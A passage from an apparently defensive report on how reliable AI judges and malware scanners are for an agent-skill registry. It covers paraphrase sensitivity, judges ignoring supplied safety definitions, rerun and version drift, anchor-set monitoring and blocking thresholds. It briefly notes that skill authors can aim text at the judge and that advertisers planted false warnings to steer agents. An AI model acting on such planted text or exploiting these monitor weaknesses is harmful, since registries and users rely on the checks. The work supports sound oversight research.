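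Rewording the judge's prompt lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points for coherence ratings, but by only 3.4 to 5.7 points for three tasks with two possible answers. Coherence remained the least stable task when the researchers reduced its scale to two levels, so the number of options doesn't fully explain the difference. How coherent a summary is is also a vaguer question than whether a statement is true.

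### Twelve prompts for one judge

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the largest effects. Six language models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4-6 then judged every answer with each of 12 prompts. All 12 prompts defined a harmful answer as one with specific, actionable information that enables the harm.

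The prompts varied in two planned ways. Half told the judge to assess an answer claim by claim, and half asked for one overall assessment. Half gave the judge the role of a safety expert, and half described the task neutrally. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations. The next table gives the share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labelled harmful:

| | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
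|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert role | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, neutral | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall, expert role | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Overall, neutral | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

The rate ranges from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 percentage points (interval 20.4 to 28.7). At least about a quarter of the answers must have changed label between the prompts with the lowest and highest rates, since flips in opposite directions cancel out in a rate. The swing was 18.6 points for GLM-5, 17.1 for Sonnet's own answers and 13.8 for Kimi K2.5, but only 4.2 for MiniMax M2 and 2.1 for GPT-4.1.

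Surface wording had the largest effect. With structure and role held fixed, changing the wording moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points. Averages calculated from the table differ by 17 points between the second and third wordings, 7 points between the two structures, and 2 points between the two roles.

Zhang suggests that phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist" made the judge stricter. But the third wording was also the strictest among the neutral prompts, which give the judge no role. One of these began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level", which hardly sounds stricter than the first version, "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", so the cause may lie elsewhere in the prompts. No independent reader confirmed that the 12 prompts were equivalent, so some of the swing could reflect real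 differences in meaning.

The models' safety rankings changed less than the rates. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.89, where 1 means the same order. DeepSeek V3 stayed the least safe and MiniMax M2 the safest. GLM-5 and Sonnet had similar rates, and Zhang reports that their order reversed between at least two prompts in 83.6% of bootstrap samples. In the published rates, only two of the 15 pairs of models clearly swap places: GLM-5 with Sonnet, and Kimi K2.5 with Sonnet. A poorly worded prompt would therefore matter less to someone who uses the judge to compare models than to a registry, which acts on individual verdicts.

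The size of the change also depended heavily on the subject of the request. The harmful rate moved by 39.6 points for copyright requests, but by 3.5 for cybercrime, 5.4 for misinformation and 4.3 for chemical and biological topics. Averaged over the six models, the rate across all requests moved by about 12 points. Copyright requests, a quarter of the total, accounted for 9 or 10 of those points, so the overall change mostly reflects judgments about whether a passage reproduces protected text. The judge was fairly stable on cybercrime, the category closest to a registry's concerns.

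In a second experiment, Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judges. Average kappa between prompts fell from 0.62 with Sonnet alone to 0.47, and average tau fell to 0.74. GLM-5, which received only the third wordings, labelled 14.2% of answers harmful. It was more lenient than Sonnet, which averaged about 17% under those wordings, yet it appeared to be the strictest of the three judges. It is easy to misjudge which judge is stricter when they use different prompts.

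Zhang had no human labels, so could not say which prompt was most accurate. Unreadable outputs made up 4.6% of the total, and the check on them is hard to rely on because its swing for GLM-5 is 6.4 points, compared with 18.6 in the main results.

### When people confirm that the meaning is the same

Weng and colleagues controlled more carefully for changes in meaning. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original policy on six points, including scope, exceptions, strictness and the judge's default action. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found every point unchanged. The researchers also wrote strict and lenient versions of the policy, which should produce different verdicts.

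| Judge | Changes on rerun | Excess flips, same meaning | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

When the policy became more lenient, even Gemini 3 Flash, the judge most affected by rewording, changed more than four times as many verdicts as when the policy was only reworded. Across all five judges, only one verdict moved in the wrong direction, from safe to unsafe. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength".

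Changing the wording alone changed more verdicts than rerunning did for three of the four smaller judges. Moving exceptions from the middle of the policy to a separate section at the start had the largest effect on Haiku and DeepSeek, with excess flips of 6.4% and 9.1%. Swapping in synonyms usually had much less effect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a business task, where synonyms moved the results by 3.2 percentage points, which could be chance, and restructured clauses moved them by 8.4 to 28.1 points. A test that only swaps synonyms will probably make a judge look more stable than it is.

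In 153 of 735 comparisons, Gemini 3 Flash returned output that a program could not read. Counting all of these as flips raises its excess rate from 7.6% to 26.6%.

GPT-5.6-sol provides the best evidence that a judge can be stable under paraphrase. Rewording the prompt changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did, and the model still responded to the lenient policy. Weng and colleagues still call it fragile, largely because 31% of its flips were on clear cases after a rewrite that kept the meaning. But this figure doesn't measure how often verdicts flipped, and flips scattered at random could produce a similar one. Three of the five types of rewrite kept the meaning, so if half of the cases were clear, about 30% of random flips would fall in this category. The 31% therefore suggests that the remaining noise affects clear cases as much as ambiguous ones, not that the wording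 causes it.

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, also describe their judge as consistent under paraphrase. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of model outputs from 0 to 1 with two wordings of its prompt. The scores had a correlation of 0.91 for final responses, 0.67 for full outputs and 0.58 for the reasoning alone. Only the correlation for final responses is encouraging. Correlation also doesn't detect a uniform shift. If the new wording added 0.2 to every score, the correlation would be perfect, but many items could cross a threshold for blocking.

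A judge's stability may not carry over to another policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess flip rate of the four small judges under the main policy but the largest under a second one. The judges also tended to flip on different items, with any two sharing fewer than 20% of the items on which either flipped. A panel of judges may therefore reduce the effects of wording more than it reduces shared errors.

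### Judges that keep their own definition of harm

A judge could pass every paraphrase test by ignoring its instructions. To find out whether judges apply the definition they receive, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 of them, mainly on whether users' requests were safe. They used two measures:

```
context sensitivity = share of labels that change when the prompt
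                      adds information about the item
steerability        = share of labels that change when the prompt
                      uses a different definition of safety
```

To test how context affects judges, the researchers gave them explanations of slang or recent events mentioned in a request. On 194 English requests built around terms that appeared after July 2024, the explanations raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06. They did not consistently help on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because the judges' training data already covered most of the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. Context therefore seems to affect judgments mainly when it supplies information missing from the training data.

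In the steerability test, one new definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a risk category unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help. On the multilingual requests, more than 15% of labels should have changed under these definitions, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Removing the ordinary definition made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that the judges had been relying on what they learned in training.

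The researchers then kept the definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety. Steerability more than doubled. The judges could evidently understand the new rules but were less likely to follow them when that meant calling something "safe" that their training had taught them was unsafe. Most also followed an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, though the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya still judged 15–45% of harmful requests unsafe when the rule made them safe.

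Neither measure was consistently related to how well a judge agreed with human labels. The usual validation, which uses a conventional definition of harm, therefore can't show whether a judge would follow an unusual one. Both measures also count every changed label, whether or not the change was correct, so high sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean good judgment. Nemotron, a safety model, was the most sensitive judge to both relevant and irrelevant context. Accuracy under the new definition is more informative than the number of changed labels.

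These results seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, whose judges changed 32–71% of their verdicts under a lenient policy. Part of the difference comes from their choice of cases. They drew half of their main sample from cases that humans had labelled differently under strict and lenient standards, so perhaps half of the verdicts should have changed. By that measure, Haiku changed too few verdicts and DeepSeek too many, though both moved in the right direction.

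The danger for a registry is greatest where its definition differs from common ideas of malware. Suppose its codebook allows a skill to read a session token if the skill's description discloses this. A judge that associates such tokens with theft may still flag a note-syncing skill that follows the rule. Asking the judge a factual question with neutral answers may fix this. In Sanko and Tian's results, a codebook's question worked much better than asking judges to look for malware, which suggests that judges can follow such a question.

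### Rubrics written for a single item

More specific instructions leave a judge less room to apply its own standard. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a separate rubric for each request in a safety test. An average rubric contained 4.5 safety criteria, each with exemptions. For a request about inhaling gas from cream canisters, the criteria covered such things as production steps and attractive descriptions of the effects. The researchers compared three judges with human labels on 236 model responses:

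| Judge | Generic prompt | Definition of the risk category | Item-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.7% | 90.3% |

Hy3 matched the human label on 225 responses when given rubrics written for each request, up from 206 without them. Detailed definitions of the risk category hardly helped, so the gain came from the request-specific criteria, not simply from a longer prompt. Hy3 also wrote the rubrics, which may have given it an advantage, but the other two judges improved as well.

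Agreement between the judges also rose, from kappas of 0.56–0.77 to 0.83–0.86. This is weaker evidence of quality, because all three judges received the same rubric and would repeat any mistake in it. For skills, a model could write the rubric from the purpose declared in the skill's description, then judge the instructions against it. But the skill's author also writes the description, and a broad description could produce a permissive rubric.

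Explicit rules also help when a registry uses one codebook for everything, as most will. Across 64 prompt variants, Nakamura and colleagues found that classification rules improved agreement with humans more than any other feature, though only by about 0.03. Giving the model a role added about 0.01. In *Introducing HALC* (2025), a study of automated coding, 40 of the 41 prompts that reached an alpha of at least 0.67 contained detailed instructions from the codebook. Such instructions therefore seem nearly necessary, but they may not be enough.

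### A paraphrase test for a registry

In most of these experiments, the models judged other models' responses, users' requests or ordinary texts. Weng and colleagues came closest to a registry's task by having models judge agents' actions, but none of the experiments varied the prompt of a judge that reads skills. A registry can reuse these methods, but it has to measure its own flip rate. It should expect wording to matter most where its definition is vague. Because an instruction's author may write text aimed at the judge, a judge that gives stable verdicts on ordinary skills may still be open to manipulation.

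*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommended paraphrasing the prompt, rerunning part of the data and comparing the labels with Krippendorff's alpha. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, turned this into a software package that treats each paraphrase as a coder. A registry could adapt the test as follows:

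1. Draw a sample of skills that includes borderline cases. Fix the model, its settings and the evidence it receives.
2. Write four paraphrases of the codebook. Reorder clauses and move exceptions as well as replacing words, but keep the labels and output format the same. Ask two people to check separately that each version has the same scope, exceptions, threshold and default.
3. Run the original three times and each paraphrase once on every skill. Record unreadable answers as missing.
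4. Report the share of skills whose label changes, the flag rate under each wording, and alpha across the wordings. Calculate alpha across the three reruns too.
5. Add a deliberately stricter codebook and check that the right verdicts change. This catches a judge that is stable because it ignores the definition.

Suppose a registry tests 500 skills with five wordings of the judge's prompt, including the original. The judge flags 40 skills under all five wordings, 440 under none, and the remaining 20 under two. For each of those 20 skills, 6 of the 10 pairs of wordings produce different verdicts.

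```
skills that flip = 20 / 500 = 4%
flags            = 40 × 5 + 20 × 2 = 240 of 2,500 labels

Do = (20 × 6/10) / 500 = 0.024
De = 2 × 240 × 2,260 / (2,500 × 2,499) = 0.174

alpha = 1 − 0.024 / 0.174 = 0.86
```

An alpha of 0.86 is above 0.80, which Barrie and colleagues use as a guide but not as a pass mark. Yet the verdict depends on the wording for 20 of the 60 skills that any version flags, a one-third share that is not obvious from the alpha or the 4%. The share of skills that flip also tends to grow as a registry adds paraphrases, so results are comparable only if they use the same number of wordings. To separate the effect of wording from noise, the registry can compare Do, the average disagreement between two wordings, with the average disagreement between two reruns of the same wording. If reruns disagree on 1% of skills, wording accounts for about 1.4 of the 2.4 points of disagreement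 between wordings.

One response to a poor result is to take a majority vote across several wordings of the prompt. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, gave the older model GPT-4o mini 20 equivalent prompts for sorting questions by the type of answer they expect, and its accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%. Voting over ten prompts raised average accuracy by about 9% and removed most of the variation, but took ten times as many model calls. Voting also changes the judge, so a registry that adopted it would need to measure the judge's errors again.

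Reviewers can save time by first reading the skills whose labels change with the prompt. Nakamura and colleagues found that models often change their labels on the same texts that people find ambiguous. If reviewers also disagree about one of these skills, the codebook probably needs another rule. If they agree, the codebook is clear enough for people, and the registry should try a different model or a narrower question.

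## How judgements change over time

Suppose a registry's judge flags 30% of new skills in one month and 35% in the next. Publishers may be uploading riskier skills, or the judge may have become stricter, and the flag rate alone can't show which. A judge's results can change for four reasons, each with a rough counterpart among human coders:

| Source of change | Human counterpart | How to check for it |
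|---|---|---|
| Randomness between runs | A coder's occasional slip | Run the same judge twice on the same skills |
| A new model version | A new coder takes over | Run the old and new models on the same skills |
| Changed instructions | A revised codebook | Run both prompts on the same skills |
| A changed population of skills | A coder meets unfamiliar cases | Have people label a sample of recent skills |

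Human coders also get tired, and their standards shift. A coder may start to miss things after six hours of reading skills, and a careless skill may look harmless after fifty malicious ones. A model that receives each skill in a separate request isn't affected by the ones it judged before. But a new model version can change every verdict at once, whereas people usually drift gradually and separately, so a team can notice when one coder starts to differ from the rest.

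Very little of the evidence on these changes comes from security. One study reran judges on skills, and another reran a scanner for software bugs. The studies of new versions, anchors and changing populations used research proposals, essays, chatbot conversations and film recommendations. A registry can use the same methods, but its numbers may differ.

### Running the same judge twice

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, ran four skill scanners three times each, with Qwen3.6 as the language model. One of their seven test sets, MalWild, contains 129 skills from public registries, 95 of them malicious. The next table shows how many skills did not get the same verdict in all three runs:

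| Scanner | Verdict changed, MalWild | Verdict changed, other six sets | F1 on MalWild (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | 16.3% | 1.2–6.3% | 0.90 ± 0.01 |
| skill-vetter (community) | 33.3% | 2.5–11.0% | 0.89 ± 0.02 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | 57.4% | 11.7–42.2% | 0.65 ± 0.03 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 64.3% | 11.2–31.9% | 0.73 ± 0.06 |

Across three runs, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 83 of the 129 skills. When the runs disagree about whether to block a skill, they split two to one, which means two of the three pairs of runs disagree. On average, two runs therefore differed on about 43% of the skills, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. The F1 scores changed much less because the runs made roughly the same number of mistakes, but on different skills. A publisher whose skill is scanned only once could not tell that another scan might reverse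 the result.

On MalWild, all four scanners were less stable than the judge of Liu and colleagues, which gave 94.5% of skills the same verdict all three times. On the other six sets, Cisco's scanner was about as stable as that judge, while SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard were still less stable. The scanners' designs probably explain part of the difference. AI-Infra-Guard has one stage that looks for problems and another that can dismiss them. A single serious finding is enough to block a skill, so the verdict changes if the second stage dismisses that finding in one run and keeps it in the next. AI-Infra-Guard returns only a score, and Yang, Ying and colleagues chose the cut-off for blocking, so a different cut-off might give steadier verdicts.

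A model's verdicts can vary between runs even at temperature zero, because small numerical differences and the way a provider groups requests can change the output. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two chatbots' answers to 50 questions, ten times each, at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 questions, but on the other ten, about a third of the pairs of runs gave different verdicts. The same chatbot won overall in every run, so repeat runs can support a comparison between two systems even when individual verdicts vary.

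Repeated searches for software bugs also produce different findings. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran the same scan ten times. The number of findings per run stayed fairly stable, but of the 243 different findings across all runs, only 56 appeared every time and 55 appeared just once.

One remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which also compared pairs of answers, the majority verdict needed an average of 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs. Running the judge that many times would be expensive for every skill on a registry but affordable for the few it is about to block.

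### Agreement with itself and with another model

A direct comparison of the two kinds of agreement comes from Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*. They studied whether advertisers could steer AI agents by planting false warnings about invented ingredients or contract terms. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 1,600 explanations that agents gave for their rankings and assigned ten yes-or-no labels to each, such as whether the agent had taken the warning at face value. Haiku labelled every explanation twice, at temperature zero, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite labelled them once. The table gives Cohen's kappa:

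| Label | Haiku with itself | Haiku with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All ten labels together | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Took the claim at face value | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Treated the claim as one factor among several | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Dismissed the claim from its own knowledge | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Accepted the claim but gave other factors more weight | 0.94 | 0.38 |

Raw agreement was 99.5% between Haiku's two passes and 95.6% between Haiku and Gemini, so changing the model caused about nine times as many disagreements as rerunning it. The gap was widest on the three labels that depend on how much weight an agent gave the claim. Haiku labelled about 160 explanations as treating the claim as one factor among several. It applied that label consistently, but the published rates imply that Gemini gave the same label to only about 34 of those explanations.

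Davidson and colleagues found that their main conclusions held with either judge, because both judges gave the same most common label for each of the eight agents. Rarer results depended more on the judge. Haiku labelled 10.6% of explanations as showing the agent resisting the manipulation, while Gemini labelled 3.1% that way. Malicious skills are also rare in a registry, so the registry should measure stability and reproducibility separately for the "malicious" label.

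### When a new model replaces the old one

Consistent judgements from Haiku also don't show whether its next version would make the same ones. A registry may not know that its model has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where a provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name.

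*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an average effect of 1.18 across eight repetitions of an experiment with a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026. In June, eight repetitions with the same protocol and model name all gave exactly zero. The paper concludes that the provider silently updated the model, but a fault in the experiment's own software could also explain the zeros.

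Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three replacements under tighter control. They used open-weight models, whose files they could fix exactly, to score proposals for machine learning research. Human reviewers had already identified defects in these proposals. The table shows what happened when each new model took over, with changes in the average score measured in standard deviations (SD):

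| Replacement | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Part beyond same-version reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The most dramatic change was with Mistral, where the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score and 59% of the top-scoring selection changed. But reruns of a single Mistral version also changed about 45% of the selection, so most of that turnover was not due to the new version. The identical scores are a more serious problem. Only about 20 of the 300 proposals had a different score, so at least 70 of the 90 in the top 30% were tied with proposals that missed the cut.

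The average risk score can stay the same even when a new judge no longer separates risky skills from harmless ones. Suppose an old judge gives 80 harmless skills a score of 2 and 20 risky ones a score of 7, for an average of 3. A new judge that gives all 100 skills a 3 has the same average.

Reading the new Mistral judge's explanations wouldn't have exposed the fault either, because it still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, so the fault lay in turning that assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same model's scores did not bunch together when it rated code reviews. A registry therefore has to test a new model with the registry's own prompt and skills.

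Gemma's average hardly changed between versions, but its ranking of the proposals changed more than either of the other models' rankings did, after accounting for reruns. The new version was much stricter on weak proposals (0.80 SD) and more lenient on strong ones (0.43 SD), and these shifts largely cancelled out in the average. This was not necessarily a decline. On a set of clearly sound and clearly flawed proposals, the new Gemma separated the two groups almost four times as widely as the old one, and Qwen also improved. Thresholds and error rates measured on an old version can become useless even when the new version is a better judge.

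Zhang and Yang also asked whether the versions disagreed because one knew more than the other. They tested this with an "information ladder", on which both versions received progressively more help:

1. On the first rung, the judge saw only the proposal and the scoring rubric.
2. On the second, both versions also received an identical packet of facts about the proposal.
3. On the third, they received a short list of its defects, derived from the human reviews.

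Each kind of help had a matching placebo, such as irrelevant facts or the defects of a different proposal. If missing knowledge caused the gap between versions, the real facts should have closed it. They narrowed it by only 0.06 SD, with an interval that included zero, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. The format of the packet therefore seems to matter more than its content. Lists of defects appeared to help Qwen, but the result did not replicate on Mistral.

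This makes a simple knowledge gap an unlikely explanation, but the facts covered only about 5% of the defects that reviewers had found, and the lists covered 29%. Evidence chosen by experts might work better. Giving a registry's old and new judges the same scanner reports won't necessarily make their verdicts agree again.

Newer model versions aren't reliably stricter. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 on the same task, while the larger of two DeepSeek models was more lenient than the smaller. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version changes it tested changed how severely models graded essays, but in no consistent direction. Agreement with human graders rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4 and fell when Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5.

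Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls before a new judge goes live. The operator first checks whether the judge still spreads out its scores, and does not deploy it if they bunch together. If the order of items has changed by more than reruns would explain, the operator rescores everything or keeps the old judge. If the scores have only moved up or down, adjusting the threshold may be enough. Zhang and Yang settled the exact cut-offs for these checks after seeing much of their data, so the cut-offs are a starting point. A small test can also understate the change. GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's scores fell on different sides of the acceptance threshold for 12.5% of the test items but 33% of the larger pool.

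Changed instructions need the same check. Paraphrasing can affect judgements, as described earlier, and deliberate improvements can have mixed results. Yang, Ying and colleagues added advice to skill-vetter's prompt based on the mistakes they had seen. With GPT-5.4, false alarms on 150 harmless skills fell from about 66 to 9. On another test set, Qwen3.6 missed slightly more attacks with the new prompt, and F1 fell from 0.45 to 0.40.

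### Separating a changed judge from changed inputs

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, offers a way to find out whether the judge or its inputs have changed. Li's example is a company whose judge scores a chatbot's answers. If the average score falls, either the chatbot has got worse or the judge has become harsher. The method relies on an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with human labels that never change:

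1. Before monitoring starts, people score the anchors, and nobody alters their scores afterwards. The judge scores the same anchors, and the average gap between judge and human becomes the baseline.
2. During normal operation, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor after every few ordinary items. Li's main setup had 200 anchors and rescored one for every five items.
3. A statistical test checks whether the gap on the anchors has moved away from the baseline.
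4. A second test watches the scores of ordinary items.
5. If only the second test raises an alarm, the inputs have probably changed. If the anchor test also raises one, before the other or within a set waiting period after it, the method blames the judge.

Because the anchors and their human scores stay the same, only a change in the judge can shift the anchor test's results beyond random variation. A wave of malicious uploads to a registry would raise the flag rate but wouldn't affect the judge's verdicts on the anchors.

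The usual way to monitor such a gap is to repeat an ordinary significance test whenever a new result arrives. Each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 5% test on a rolling window, Li got false alarms in 75% of simulated streams where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. All scores run from 0 to 1. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the judge has become harsher:

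```
gap    = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2
factor = 1 + λ × (baseline gap − gap)
money  = all the factors so far, multiplied together
```

The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%, however long the game lasts and however often someone checks. Li runs ten such games, one for each direction of change in each of five scoring criteria, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

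Suppose λ is 0.5 and the judge originally matched the human scores on average, so the baseline gap is 0.5. If the new judge scores every anchor 0.2 below its human label, the gap is 0.4 and each anchor multiplies the money by 1.05. The money passes 100 after 95 anchors. With one anchor for every five ordinary items, the judge would handle about 475 ordinary items before the alarm.

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items drawn from real chatbot answers and summaries. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised most scores by less than 0.08. Rescoring the anchors revealed this change in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. Using only 50 anchors and rescoring them a quarter as often revealed it in 4 of 60. A stricter prompt caused a larger change, and the method correctly attributed it to the judge in 110 of 120 streams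 of chatbot answers. In the other ten, the test on ordinary items detected a change too long before the test on anchors did.

The method has several blind spots:

- If the judge and the inputs change together, it reports only the changed judge.
- It pools all topics, so it may miss a judge that has changed only on, say, skills that handle passwords.
- It compares the judge with its own baseline, so it won't detect mistakes that the judge was already making.
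- It tracks the average gap. If a new judge becomes stricter on some anchors and equally lenient on others, as Gemma nearly did, the average may not move.

A registry can reduce the last problem by testing risky and harmless anchors separately. If a judge can no longer tell them apart, its judgements of the two groups will have shifted in opposite directions.

### When the judge stays the same but the skills change

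A judge can also become less accurate without changing. If attackers move to a method that its prompt doesn't cover, the judge will miss the new attacks but still judge the anchors as before. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call any such loss of agreement with human standards "judge drift", even if the model is unchanged.

They tested this with a judge that rated customer-service chatbot conversations from 1 to 5. After item 214 in each stream of 500, they abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations. In streams where low-scoring conversations came first, their results imply that the average error of a fixed judge based on GPT-5.4-nano fell from roughly 0.85 to 0.6. The judge was better at rating the later conversations. On a registry, a change in the mix could just as easily increase the error.

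Kleinkop and colleagues then revised the prompt at intervals using human ratings of earlier conversations. This helped until the mix of conversations changed. One method that rewrote the scoring rubric had an average error of 0.37 just before the change and 0.66 just after, when it did 12% worse than never revising the prompt. By the end of the stream, after further revisions, it did 25% better than never revising. The prompt may have become too specialised to the earlier conversations, although the experiment doesn't prove this. A registry that rewrites its prompt after a wave of one kind of malware could have the same problem.

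Recovery was faster when errors on recent items triggered the revisions than when the revisions followed a fixed timetable. But the judge received an error-free human rating immediately after every item. A registry would have to wait for expert reviews, and the experts might disagree.

Netflix uses a regular human sample instead. In Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, judges decide whether short texts explaining why a film or show was recommended are good enough to display. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts. The sample covers texts that the judge accepted, sent back for revision and rejected, and it favours newer titles. The majority label becomes the reference standard, and the judge has to meet this condition:

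```
judge's score ≥ average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores
```

If three raters correctly reject 90%, 86% and 82% of the bad texts, their average is 86% and the standard deviation is 4 points. The judge then has to reject at least 78%, which is two standard deviations below the average. This is fairer than a fixed threshold, because people also do worse in a week with difficult cases. But the judge can also pass with more mistakes when the raters are careless or the guidelines are vague. With only three raters, the standard deviation is very uncertain.

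The judge passed every weekly check during a five-week trial, so Kong and colleagues have not yet seen how well their plan for retuning it works. The reviews still helped people notice problems that the scores did not reflect, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural settings. When such problems recur, the team revises the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

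A registry needs a set of skills with fixed labels as well as fresh samples. Fresh samples can reveal new kinds of mistakes, but they won't show that the raters and the judge are slowly becoming more lenient together, because the two will still agree. Comparing the judge's new verdicts with the fixed labels would show the judge's part of that shift. The registry also has to choose its weekly sample carefully. ClawHub's judge labelled about 0.3% of skills malicious, so a random sample of 300 would contain about one that the judge would label malicious.

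### A worked check on 200 anchors

Suppose a registry has 200 anchor skills and the provider of its judge model releases a new model. The operator runs the new judge on the anchors and compares its labels with the old judge's. Twelve skills change from clean to flagged, two change from flagged to clean, and the other 186 keep their labels.

An exact McNemar test considers only the 14 skills that changed. If the two judges were equally strict, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin flip. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 in either direction:

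```
p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2^14
  = 212 / 16,384
  = 0.013
```

The numbers 1, 14 and 91 count the ways that none, one or two of the 14 changes could go in the less common direction. A p-value of 0.013 is good evidence that the new judge flags more of these skills, but it doesn't show that the new judge is worse. The test would also miss changes that went equally in both directions. If the 14 changes had split 7 to 7, the p-value would have been 1.

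The operator should keep using the old judge's decisions if it is still available, and otherwise send the new judge's flags to human reviewers. The operator should then confirm that only the model changed, and not the prompt, the settings or the scanner reports given to the judge. Running each judge on the anchors again will show how many of the 14 changes are noise.

The operator should then compare the changed verdicts with the frozen human labels. If people labelled ten of the 12 newly flagged skills risky, the new judge has probably improved. If they labelled ten of them harmless, it has mostly added false alarms, and the registry should reject the new model or revise the prompt and test again. If the operator adopts the new judge, its verdicts on the anchors become the new baseline, and the registry has to measure the new judge's error rates again. The net increase of ten flags, or 5%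 of the anchors, doesn't predict the change across the whole registry, because an anchor set normally has a far higher share of risky and borderline skills.

This test suits a single planned check. An operator who repeated it every week at the 5% level could expect up to two or three false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring needs a method like Li's. Near-copies among the anchors would also make the evidence look stronger than it is.

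Even good anchors become less useful over time. If the registry changes its policy on, say, session tokens, the old labels no longer represent the standard the judge should meet. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time and calculating a new baseline. Newly published skills may also contain types of attack that the anchors don't cover, so a judge can pass every check and still miss them. And if a team keeps adjusting its prompt until the judge gets the anchors right, or if the anchors end up in a model's training data, good results on them will be weaker evidence that the judge is reliable.

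Replacing part of the anchor set at a time is safer. The same judge should label the outgoing and incoming anchors on the same day, so that nobody mistakes a difference between the skills for a change in the judge.

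## What level of agreement justifies automatic blocking

No level of agreement justifies automatic blocking on its own, because a coefficient counts a missed theft and a false accusation as the same kind of mistake. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 skills are risky and that two judges label all of them:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risky skills flagged | 60 | 100 |
| Risky skills missed | 40 | 0 |
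| Harmless skills flagged | 0 | 62 |
| Harmless skills passed | 900 | 838 |
| Raw agreement with the correct labels | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| Expected agreement for kappa | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.73 | 0.73 |

If the registry blocked every flagged skill, the lenient judge would block no harmless skills but would let through 40 of the risky ones, or two fifths. The strict judge would stop every risky skill but also block 62 harmless ones. Both agreement coefficients fall between the customary thresholds of 0.667 and 0.80, so those thresholds don't distinguish the judges. Raw agreement is slightly higher for the lenient judge.

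### Tests for replacing a human annotator

Some researchers ask a more practical question, which is whether a judge can take a human annotator's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose this procedure:

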